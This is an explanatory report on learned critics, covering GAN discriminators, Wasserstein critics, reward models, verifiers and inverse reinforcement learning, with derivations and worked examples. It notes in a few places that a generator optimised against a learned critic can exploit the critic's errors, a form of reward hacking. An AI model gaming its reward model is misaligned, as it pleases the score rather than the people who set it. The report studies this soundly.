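# From GAN discriminators to reward models and verifiers: how learned critics came to train language models

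## What a learned critic is and how it trains a generator

A learned critic is a machine-learning model that evaluates the outputs of another model, called the generator. Its evaluations help train the generator or choose among several of the generator's outputs. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the generator is called the policy.

The critics that train chatbots and reasoning models in 2026 (reward models, verifiers and written judges) descend from two research traditions, adversarial learning and preference learning. Adversarial learning took off in 2014 with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which an image generator learns from a classifier that separates real pictures from generated ones. Preference learning fits a scoring model to people's choices between two outputs.

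### Tasks that people can judge but not specify

Reinforcement learning usually starts with a reward function that someone has written. This is easy for a game, where a win can earn a positive number and a loss a negative one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder example of a robot scrambling an egg. The reward function would have to turn the robot's sensor readings into a number, and it is not clear what the formula should be. A rough formula often produces behavior that scores well but isn't what people wanted. Yet almost anyone can judge whether the egg came out right by looking at it.

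The behavior people want from a language model is also hard to express as a single number, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of two chatbots that each wrote a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Readers can't look up which poem is better the way they can look up who the president is, but they will readily pick one. Lambert's intuition is that such choices make good training data because people and AI models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. This is presumably least true when a bad answer looks like a good one.

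Having people assign all the rewards themselves would take too much time. Christiano and colleagues were working with systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and no one can grade all of it. People are also inconsistent graders. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), human trainers who give numerical rewards directly often let the number depend on how the system currently behaves, so the same action can earn different rewards at different stages of training.

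A learned critic avoids both problems. People supply a limited number of judgments in a form they find easy, a model learns to predict those judgments, and the model then scores everything the generator produces. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. But the score is a prediction, and a generator trained to raise it may learn to produce outputs for which the prediction is wrong.

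### Language models and likelihood training

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It does so one token at a time, each conditional on the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product:

$$p_\theta(w) = p_\theta(w_1)\; p_\theta(w_2 \mid w_1) \cdots p_\theta(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

Here $w$ is a text of $n$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_n$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.36. To generate text, the model samples a token from its distribution, appends it and repeats.

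Likelihood training adjusts $\theta$ so that the texts in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimizing the negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,\log p_\theta(w)\,\right]$$

For the three-token answer, the loss is $-\ln 0.36 \approx 1.02$, and it falls toward zero as the three probabilities approach 1. The method needs no critic because the right answer is always the next token in the dataset, which is also why it works at the scale of the web.

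The loss has no term for quality, however. It treats every text in the dataset as equally worth imitating, and it isn't computed on text the model generates itself. Lambert gave the raw model Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then went on to list governors, senators, an internet gambling law and a plant-breeding convention, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two sentences. Part of that further training was also likelihood training, on well-chosen questions and answers, so the difference isn't all due to a critic. A critic adds information about whole responses that the model itself produced, including which ones to avoid.

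### Choosing among samples

The simplest way to use a critic is best-of-n sampling, which does not train the generator. The generator produces n outputs for one prompt, the critic scores each, and the user gets the output with the highest score. In one of Lambert's examples, four answers to a prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the user gets the first.

How much this helps depends on both the generator and the critic. Suppose a generator solves a problem in 20% of its attempts. Among ten independent attempts, at least one is right with probability $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$, so a perfect critic would raise the success rate from 20% to 89%. A critic that picked at random would leave it at 20%. If all ten attempts fail, no critic can pick a correct one. Lambert's companion code therefore compares runs that select by reward with control runs that select at random. If both perform equally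 well, the critic isn't improving the selection.

Best-of-n requires n samples for every prompt. One can instead train the generator on the selected samples by maximizing their likelihood, so that a single sample from it is better. Lambert calls this rejection sampling and uses "best-of-N" for selection without training, while *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses both names for the selection step alone.

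### Turning the score into a training signal

Some critics return a probability and others a score that can be any real number. The sigmoid function converts a score $z$ into a probability, and the logit, its inverse, converts a probability $p$ back:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The sigmoid function converts a score, or logit (the logarithm of the odds), into a probability, so 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. A discriminator applies the sigmoid to its score for one output to get the probability that the output is real. Reward model training applies it to the difference between two outputs' scores to get the probability that a person prefers one to the other.

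Policy gradient methods use the critic's score to change the generator. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the generator answers prompt $x$ with $y$, and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The quantity to maximize is the average score, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the parameters, and the gradient of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so that

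$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the generator's own outputs, so one can estimate it by sampling. Each sample moves the parameters in the direction that makes it more probable, in proportion to its reward. The formula doesn't use the derivative of $r$, so the critic can be a neural network, a person or a short script. A GAN generator, in contrast, learns from gradients that flow back through its classifier.

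Suppose a generator has two possible answers, A with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ and B with probability $1 - \sigma(\theta)$, and the critic scores A at 3 and B at 1. At $\theta = 0$, each answer has probability 0.5, and the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With a learning rate of 1, sampling A moves $\theta$ by $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ and raises A's probability to 0.82. Sampling B moves $\theta$ by $1 \times (-0.5) = -0.5$ and lowers A's probability to 0.38, even though A is the better answer. The two moves average to +0.5, which is the correct gradient, but a single sample can move $\theta$ in the wrong direction.

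The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, a typical reward for the prompt, from the reward before multiplying. With a baseline of 2, answer A counts as +1 and answer B as −1, so sampling either one moves $\theta$ by +0.5, which raises the probability of A to 0.62. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer reduces the noise without changing the average gradient, and in this small example it removes the noise entirely.

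### Keeping the generator near its starting point

Left running, the update above would drive A's probability toward 1. That is right if the critic is right. To limit the damage when it is wrong, most training from human preferences adds a cost for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the generator from before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance. It is the average, over outputs drawn from one distribution, of the logarithm of how much more probable that distribution makes them than the other does:

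$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. If $P$ gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while $Q$ gives them 0.5 each, the divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is 0.37, and with the roles exchanged it is 0.51. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

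where $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. For the two-answer generator, with its even split as the reference, setting the derivative to zero gives $\operatorname{logit}(p) = 2/\beta$ for the best probability $p$ of answer A. The 2 is the gap between the critic's scores. At $\beta = 1$ the generator settles at 0.88, and at $\beta = 4$ it gets no further than 0.62. So the penalty amounts to a decision about how far to trust the critic. Lambert notes that it has become less common where the reward comes from checking answers, and that many reasoning setups turn it off entirely.

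### Three things called a critic

In reinforcement learning, the term "critic" is older than any of the systems above and has a different meaning. An actor-critic method trains two models at once. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come from a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a half-written answer. The critic is mainly used as a learned baseline. In Lambert's example, an answer ends with a reward of 0.73. The value function's forecast rises from 0.45 early in the answer to 0.73 at the last token, so the advantage, which is the outcome minus the forecast, shrinks from 0.28 to zero. The tokens that came while the forecast was still low get most of the credit.

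Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, point out that even a quite inaccurate value function can serve as a baseline, because the gradient stays correct on average. Other actor-critic methods train the policy to maximize the value function's forecast, so a wrong forecast can lead the policy to useless behavior. Some recent algorithms don't use a value function. For example, group relative policy optimization, which is popular for reasoning models, samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

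In this report, a learned critic is a model that supplies the reward. The critic in actor-critic methods is instead a value function, which predicts future rewards. Christiano and colleagues used both kinds when they trained policies to play Atari games. A reward model fitted to human comparisons supplied the rewards, and a value function predicted them. Replacing the value function with a cruder baseline makes training noisier without changing its goal, whereas replacing the reward model changes what the system learns to do.

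Pfau and Vinyals constructed a case in which the two roles are nearly the same. The environment randomly shows either the actor's image or a real one, and gives a reward of 1 whenever the image is real. A critic that learns to predict this reward from the image is a GAN discriminator. The actor cannot affect the reward, which is decided by chance alone. It keeps moving toward whatever features the critic associates with reward, and the critic keeps lowering its predictions for those features, so the two become opponents. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy's actions do change the reward, and the value function need not oppose it.

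"Critic" can also mean a model that writes criticism. Lambert reproduces a prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models, for having a language model compare two answers, briefly explain its judgment, and then choose one or declare a tie. Policy gradient training can't use prose as a reward, so the critic must give its verdict, or a score, in a form that a program can read.

### Four kinds of judge

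Judges that supply rewards differ mainly in where their labels come from. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts learned rewards by the human input behind them: demonstrations of a task, preferences between examples, or plain-language commands. Verifiers instead learn from correctness labels, given either for the final answer or for each reasoning step. But if a model is trained on pairs of answers to score the correct one above the incorrect one, Lambert still classes it as a preference-style reward model, because the training loss compares two outputs.

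Usage also varies from paper to paper. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses "verifier" for exact string matching, a program that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions, running code against test cases, and a language model that reads the reference answer and replies yes or no. Only the last is a learned model. The others are program checkers, fixed code that returns the same result for a given output however long the generator trains.

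Practice also differs on whether to retrain the learned judge as the generator changes. Christiano and colleagues kept fitting their reward model to new comparisons while the policy trained, and found that this stopped the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. The standard recipe for language models is to train the reward model first and then optimize the language model against it, though *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes refining the reward model later with the updated language model and new human feedback.

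| Judge | What it tells apart | Where its labels come from | Does it change during the generator's training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | Real data from the generator's outputs | The known origin of each example | Yes, in alternation with the generator |
| Reward model | Preferred outputs from less preferred ones | Comparisons by people, or by another model | Usually fixed within a run; sometimes refitted on new comparisons |
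| Verifier | Correct answers or steps from incorrect ones | Known answers, or annotations of each step | Usually fixed |
| Program checker | Outputs that pass a test from outputs that fail | No training labels; it needs a reference answer or test cases | No |

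## The GAN discriminator, a classifier used to train a generator (2014–2017)

A GAN discriminator needs no human labels, because whoever runs the training already knows whether each picture came from the dataset or the generator. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) used this information as labels to train image generators without computing the likelihood of any picture.

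### The objective and the alternating updates

The generator $G$ turns a vector $z$ of random numbers into an output $G(z)$, such as a picture. The discriminator $D$ takes a picture and returns the probability that it is real. Write $p$ for the distribution of the data and $q$ for the distribution of the generator's outputs. The two networks share one objective, which the discriminator's updates raise and the generator's updates lower:

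$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is highest when real pictures score near 1, and the second is highest when generated pictures score near 0. A discriminator that makes no mistakes reaches $V = 0$. One that returns 0.5 for every picture gets $2 \log 0.5 \approx -1.386$.

Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. The discriminator first classifies a batch of real pictures and a batch of generated ones, and its parameters are adjusted to raise $V$. Those parameters then stay fixed while the generator turns a new batch of random vectors into pictures, and the generator's parameters are adjusted to lower $V$. Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator step per generator step in their experiments, mainly because it required the least computation.

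The generator's update uses the derivative of the discriminator's score with respect to every pixel. Each generated picture therefore yields thousands of numbers that indicate which pixels should get brighter or darker, whereas a policy gradient method would get a single reward. This requires outputs that can change by tiny amounts, as pixels can. The requirement became a serious obstacle for text GANs because words can't change that way.

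### What the best discriminator computes

Suppose the generator is fixed and the discriminator is flexible enough to give each output whatever score it likes, independently of the others. For a finite set of outputs, the objective is then a sum of separate terms:

$$V = \sum_x \left[\, p(x) \log D(x) + q(x) \log(1 - D(x)) \,\right]$$

The derivative of one term with respect to $D(x)$ is $p(x)/D(x) - q(x)/(1-D(x))$. Each term is concave, so the point where the derivative is zero is the maximum:

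$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}, \qquad \frac{D^*(x)}{1 - D^*(x)} = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The second equation gives the odds that the output is real. These odds equal the density ratio, which is how much more probable the output is under the data distribution than under the generator. The discriminator's logit is the logarithm of this ratio, and the later equivalence between GANs and inverse reinforcement learning builds on that fact.

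Take a world with only three possible outputs:

| Output | Data probability | Generator probability | Density ratio | Optimal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.417 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.600 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.667 |

Output A makes up half of the real data but gets the lowest score because the generator produces it too often. Output C is the rarest in the real data but gets the highest score. The score measures relative frequency, not quality. If the generator matched the data exactly, all three outputs would score 0.5. In an interview with Bauman, *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, Goodfellow compares this end state to an art critic who has to toss a coin over every image. A discriminator trained to this point would therefore be useless for grading pictures.

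Substituting $D^*$ back into $V$ shows what the generator is minimizing. Let $m = (p+q)/2$ be the average of the two distributions. Since $\log \frac{p}{p+q} = \log \frac{p}{m} - \log 2$, and likewise for $q$,

$$V(D^*, G) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m) - \log 4 = 2\, \mathrm{JSD}(p \,\|\, q) - \log 4$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the mean of the two KL terms. It is zero when the distributions are identical and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ when they have no overlap. In the example it is 0.022, so $V$ is −1.342, slightly above the minimum of −1.386, which the generator reaches only when $q = p$.

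This theoretical guarantee depends on an optimal discriminator after every generator update, and the accompanying convergence argument assumes that training can adjust the distribution $q$ directly. Real training instead takes small gradient steps on the parameters of two finite networks, and this difference between theory and practice caused most of the trouble with GANs.

### A classifier with a fixed opponent

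Estimating a density ratio by training a classifier was not new in 2014. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, used it to fit models that give every output a positive number but whose numbers don't add up to one. Normally one would divide by the total, but summing over every possible picture is out of the question. They instead drew samples from a known noise distribution $p_n$ and trained a logistic regression to separate them from the data. The probability that $x$ is a real data point takes the form

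$$\sigma\left(\log p_\theta(x) - \log p_n(x)\right)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model being fitted. The noise density is known, so the only way to improve the classifier is to improve $p_\theta$. In the journal version, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (2012), they treat the scaling constant as one more parameter to learn. Maximum likelihood would push such a parameter up forever, since a larger constant makes all the data look more probable. Here a constant that is too large makes the classifier mistake noise for data, and the loss corrects it.

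The data distribution can be recovered from the three outputs above. If the generator's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 serve as the noise, the trained classifier gives odds of 0.71, 1.5 and 2. Multiplying each by its noise probability returns the data probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Gutmann writes in *NCE and its Generalizations* that with many noise samples per data point, the method does about as well as maximum likelihood. Its updates are also steady. According to *A Family of Computationally Efficient and Simple Estimators for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2012), the gradient weights each sample by a ratio that is always below one, whereas the weight in importance sampling has no upper limit.

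Noise-contrastive estimation trains a classifier that contains the model one wants to keep, whereas a GAN uses its classifier only to train a separate generator. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the older method's main limitation as its need to evaluate the densities of both the model and the noise, which rules out a generator that can only produce samples. A fixed noise distribution also stops being informative once the model has learned the rough shape of the data. One remedy they mention is to use a previously trained model as the next source of noise, which gives a series of improving models. A GAN does this continuously, because the classifier is trained against samples from the generator as the generator improves.

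### Schmidhuber's priority claim

Jürgen Schmidhuber had published on competing neural networks since 1990, and he regards GANs as an application of that work. In *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019), he describes a controller network that chooses actions and a world model that predicts their effects. The world model learns to reduce its prediction errors, and the controller's reward is the size of those errors. To turn this into a GAN, he limits each trial to one action, gives the controller no input from its environment, and replaces its output with a training picture in a fixed fraction of trials. The environment returns 1 if the picture is in the training set and 0 if it isn't, so the world model becomes a real-or-fake classifier. This setup differs slightly from a GAN because it would label a generated copy of a training picture 1,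 while a GAN would label it as generated.

Schmidhuber also credits a 2010 web post by Niemitalo, who proposed training a network that fills in missing parts of pictures against a classifier that learns to spot the filled-in parts. Niemitalo's generator had no source of randomness, and he never built it.

The sharper dispute was over predictability minimization, which Schmidhuber introduced in 1991. An encoder turns data into a code, and predictor networks try to guess each unit of the code from the others. The encoder learns to maximize the predictors' error, which ideally makes the units statistically independent. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the most relevant earlier work with competing networks, but argued that the competition only regularizes a network that has another task. Schmidhuber replied that there was no other task, and quoted a 1996 paper in which the code units maximize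 essentially the same function that the predictors minimize.

The dispute became public in December 2016, during Goodfellow's tutorial *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* in Barcelona. Goodfellow replied publicly in March 2017. He saw no significant connection between predictability minimization and GANs, and said he had never had a problem acknowledging methods that were related, such as noise-contrastive estimation. He expected to write a joint paper with Schmidhuber on the similarities and differences, but Schmidhuber wrote his 2019 paper alone.

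Schmidhuber has the stronger case in the dispute over whether networks with opposed objectives existed before 2014. But he concedes that, as far as he knows, no paper on predictability minimization explicitly proposed using it to generate data. The density ratio matters more to the history of learned critics than the contest between networks, and noise-contrastive estimation is the closest predecessor in that respect.

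### When the discriminator becomes too accurate

Early in training, the discriminator easily recognizes generated pictures and scores them near 0, which weakens the generator's gradient. If $s$ is the discriminator's logit for a generated picture, the slope of $\log(1 - D)$ with respect to $s$ is $-D$, which has size 0.01 at $D = 0.01$. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximize $\log D$ instead of minimizing $\log(1 - D)$. This also pushes the picture's score upward, but the slope is $1 - D$, or 0.99 for the same picture.

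Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) showed in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that the problem persists as the generated pictures improve. A color picture of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, but a generator that makes it from 100 random numbers can reach only a thin surface of at most 100 dimensions within the space of all pictures. Real pictures probably lie on a thin surface too. Even when the two surfaces lie very close together, they almost never share a region of any size, just as two sheets of paper in a room meet at most along a line, which has no area.

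Under these conditions, Arjovsky and Bottou prove that a perfect discriminator exists. It gives essentially all real pictures a score of 1 and essentially all generated ones a score of 0, and its slope around them is zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at $\log 2$ however close the surfaces are. If a trained discriminator's scores and slopes are both within $\epsilon$ of the perfect one's, the gradient for the original generator loss is smaller than $M\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, where $M$ depends on the generator. The gradient therefore vanishes as the discriminator approaches the perfect one.

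They tested this on a DCGAN, a GAN built from convolutional networks, after 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data. Each time, they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose pictures looked remarkably good. Within 4,000 steps, the gradient had shrunk by up to five orders of magnitude. So with the original loss, one had to train the discriminator long enough for its gradient to be useful to the generator, but stop before the gradient became too small.

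The $\log D$ loss has a different defect. When the two distributions do overlap and the discriminator is optimal, Arjovsky and Bottou show that the generator's step follows the gradient of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The second term has the wrong sign, so it pushes the distributions apart. The first term, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$, penalizes a generator heavily for outputs that never occur in the data and lightly for leaving out real ones. If the data consists of A and B in equal parts and the generator produces only A, this divergence is just 0.69. If half of the generator's outputs never occur in the data, it is infinite. Likelihood training minimizes the divergence in the other direction, which would be infinite if the generator missed B altogether. Arjovsky and Bottou use this difference to explain why GANs that train successfully make good-looking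 pictures but lose part of the variety in the data.

When the real and generated distributions don't overlap, they model the discriminator's errors as random noise and find that the $\log D$ updates have infinite variance. They admit that it is too strong to assume the noise in the discriminator's scores is independent of the noise in its gradients. But in the DCGAN tests, the gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and updating the generator with them made the images clearly worse.

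### The Wasserstein critic

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) changed the quantity that the discriminator estimates to the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, between two distributions. If one distribution is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape it into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves.

*Wasserstein GAN* gives an example with two vertical lines in a plane. The real data is spread evenly along a line at horizontal position 0, and the generator's outputs along a parallel line at position $\theta$. When $\theta$ is not 0, the lines don't touch, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.69 however far apart they are, so it doesn't show which way to move the generated line. The Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, which shrinks steadily as the generated line approaches the real one.

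One can't compute the least work directly for pictures, but a classical duality theorem turns the problem into a search for a scoring function:

$$W(p, q) = \max_{f} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[f(x)]$$

The search covers only functions whose scores for any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs (1-Lipschitz functions). Without that limit, multiplying all the scores by a large constant could make the gap as large as desired. For the two lines with $\theta > 0$, the best function is $f = -x$, where $x$ is the horizontal position. Its average is 0 on the real line and $-\theta$ on the generated one. Its slope is the same everywhere, so it gives the generator a useful direction at any distance.

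A neural network serves as $f$. It has no final sigmoid and can return any real number, so it isn't a classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore call it a critic instead of a discriminator. Adding 10 to all the critic's scores doesn't affect training, because only the difference between the averages matters. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores likewise doesn't change how well it fits the comparisons it was trained on.

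In practice, this means the critic can't become too good to train the generator. A better-trained critic gives a more reliable gradient, so the published algorithm runs five critic updates for each generator update. To limit the slope, it clips every critic weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each critic update. Arjovsky and colleagues call this "a clearly terrible way" to do it, since a wide clipping range slows training and a narrow one can make gradients vanish again. Later versions penalize steep slopes instead. In the original experiments on 64-by-64 pictures of bedrooms, the critic's estimate of the distance fell as the pictures improved, so people could use it to track training progress.

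The WGAN design is still in use. *Benchmarking Vanilla GAN, DCGAN, and WGAN Architectures for MRI Reconstruction* (2026) compares it with two older GAN designs for reconstructing MRI scans, and cites its smoother gradients and resistance to mode collapse as reasons for including it.

### Mode collapse

In mode collapse, the generator produces only a narrow part of the variety in the data. The three-output example shows how this can happen even with an optimal discriminator. The discriminator scored A at 0.417, B at 0.6 and C at 0.667. If these scores stay fixed while the generator trains for a long time, the generator does best by producing C every time, although C makes up only a fifth of the data. Retraining the discriminator then lowers C's score to $0.2/1.2 \approx 0.17$ and raises the scores of A and B to 1. The generator switches to A or B, and the cycle can continue indefinitely.

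For this reason, Goodfellow and colleagues had warned against training the generator for too long between discriminator updates. The cause here is an out-of-date discriminator, which would affect either loss, whereas the explanation about the $\log D$ loss concerns what the generator minimizes when the discriminator is up to date. Arjovsky and colleagues argued that training the Wasserstein critic to its optimum before each generator step makes collapse impossible. That claim depends on the critic being able to represent the optimal scoring function, and a real network may be too small to do so.

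### What a finite discriminator misses

In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) asked what follows when a discriminator of limited size can only guess which samples came from the generator. They defined the neural net distance between two distributions as the largest gap in average score that any network in a given class can produce between them. It has the same form as the Wasserstein distance, but uses the class of networks in place of all 1-Lipschitz functions.

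Arora and colleagues prove that, for a discriminator with $N$ parameters, a random sample of roughly $N/\epsilon^2$ pictures (ignoring constants and logarithms) is very likely to lie within $\epsilon$ of the full distribution in neural net distance. Intuitively, networks of this size can differ from each other in only so many ways, so a large enough sample gives nearly the right average score for all of them at once. A generator that memorized and produced only those pictures would therefore fool the discriminator, even if the true distribution contained vastly more. Showing the discriminator more real pictures wouldn't help, because its size limits it.

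With a million parameters and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the theorem's formula gives about 100 million pictures, far more than the roughly 200,000 faces in CelebA, one of the datasets Arora and colleagues used in their experiments. The theorem shows only that a generator could win with limited variety, and leaves open whether ordinary training produces such a generator. On that question, they cite a follow-up study by Arora and Zhang (2017), which found the lack of diversity in practice.

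The analysis also changes what one can claim for the Wasserstein critic. In high dimensions, a sample of any realistic size from a Gaussian lies at a Wasserstein distance of at least 1.1 from the Gaussian itself, so an accurate estimate of the distance from samples would make a perfect generator look bad. According to Arora and colleagues, the network with clipped weights avoids this problem because it measures a neural net distance instead. But a low value of that distance doesn't guarantee varied output, and the argument that collapse is impossible fails for the critics used in practice.

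Like rock-paper-scissors, the game between generator and discriminator may have no equilibrium, meaning a pair of fixed strategies from which neither player gains by deviating. Arora and colleagues proved that an approximate equilibrium does exist for a mixture of enough generators, and they tested a small version with five generators and five discriminators. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the mixture raised the Inception Score, a quality measure computed with an image classifier, from 7.16 to 7.72. A single GAN with about as many parameters in total scored 7.34. Both scores were still far below the 11.24 that real pictures get.

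They add that if human vision also works like a network of moderate size, then a small neural net distance is in principle enough to make generated pictures look realistic to people, even when the generator has missed much of the true distribution. Someone checking the pictures one at a time could approve them all without noticing what is missing.

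## Discriminators as reward functions in imitation learning (2016–2018)

The discriminators described so far score finished images, and the generator learns from the gradient of those scores. In 2016, researchers applied the same kind of classifier to behavior. In imitation learning, a policy learns a task from recordings of an expert and receives no reward. A discriminator that distinguishes the expert's behavior from the policy's can supply one.

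The simplest way to imitate an expert is behavioral cloning, which uses likelihood training to teach a policy to predict the expert's actions from what the expert saw. Its errors compound because a small steering mistake, for example, puts a car somewhere the expert never drove, where the policy's next prediction is likely to be worse. Learning a reward for the whole drive avoids this because it rewards the policy for getting back on the road.

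### Inferring a reward from behavior

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. Too many reward functions fit the same behavior. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behavior optimal. This ambiguity needn't matter if the goal is only to perform well. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert it imitates, measured by the expert's own reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function.

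Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the ambiguity by treating behavior as random. They choose the distribution that matches the features of the expert's behavior and expresses no further preference. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a behavior then falls exponentially with its cost, which is the negative of its reward:

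$$p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory (the full sequence of states and actions), $c_\theta$ is the learned cost, and $Z$, the partition function, is the sum of $e^{-c_\theta}$ over all possible trajectories. If the only possible routes have costs of 1, 2 and 3, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model therefore allows for an expert who sometimes takes a worse route. The log-odds of one route against another equal the difference between their costs, and reward models use the same form to compare two outputs.

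Training adjusts the cost function to make the demonstrated trajectories more probable. The gradient is the difference between the average features of the expert's trajectories and those of the model's trajectories. If expert drivers average two left turns per trip and the model's trajectories average five, training raises the cost assigned to left turns.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted such a model to over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips held out from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. They could compute $Z$ by summing over routes on a known road map, but this sum can't be computed the same way for a robot whose physics are unknown.

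Finn, Levine and Abbeel's *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) estimates $Z$ from samples instead. It trains a policy $q$ alongside the cost and averages $e^{-c(\tau)}/q(\tau)$ over the policy's trajectories. Dividing by $q(\tau)$ corrects for how often the policy produces each trajectory. The estimate becomes very noisy if the policy rarely visits low-cost trajectories, so the method adds the expert's demonstrations to the samples and trains the policy to have low cost and high entropy, meaning that it spreads its probability over many trajectories. The method alternates between updating the cost and updating the policy, much as GAN training alternates between its two networks.

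### The equivalence with GANs

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that guided cost learning is a GAN with a particular discriminator. (Paul Christiano, who shared first authorship, turned to human preferences the following year.) The optimal discriminator is $p/(p+q)$, and an ordinary network has to learn that whole expression. But a policy can report the probability of each action it takes, so $q$ is known and only the data density $p$ remains to be learned. Finn and colleagues put the maximum-entropy model in its place:

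$$D_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\frac{1}{Z}e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}}{\frac{1}{Z}e^{-c_\theta(\tau)} + q(\tau)}, \qquad \operatorname{logit} D_\theta(\tau) = -c_\theta(\tau) - \log Z - \log q(\tau)$$

This is a normal classifier with a trainable bias, except that it subtracts $\log q(\tau)$ before applying the sigmoid. For the generator's loss, Finn and colleagues add the original GAN loss to the $\log D$ version. The sum is minus the discriminator's logit, averaged over the generator's samples:

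$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\left[\log(1-D_\theta(\tau)) - \log D_\theta(\tau)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}[c_\theta(\tau)] - H(q) + \log Z$$

where $H(q) = -\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}[\log q(\tau)]$ is the entropy. The generator's update holds $\log Z$ fixed, so the loss amounts to expected cost minus entropy, exactly what the policy minimizes in guided cost learning.

The discriminator's side takes a little more work. Let $\mu$ be an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy samples, and let $\tilde\mu = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{Z}e^{-c_\theta} + q\right)$ be its estimated density. Apart from a constant, the discriminator's loss is

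$$\log Z + \mathbb{E}_{p}[c_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log q] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\log \tilde\mu]$$

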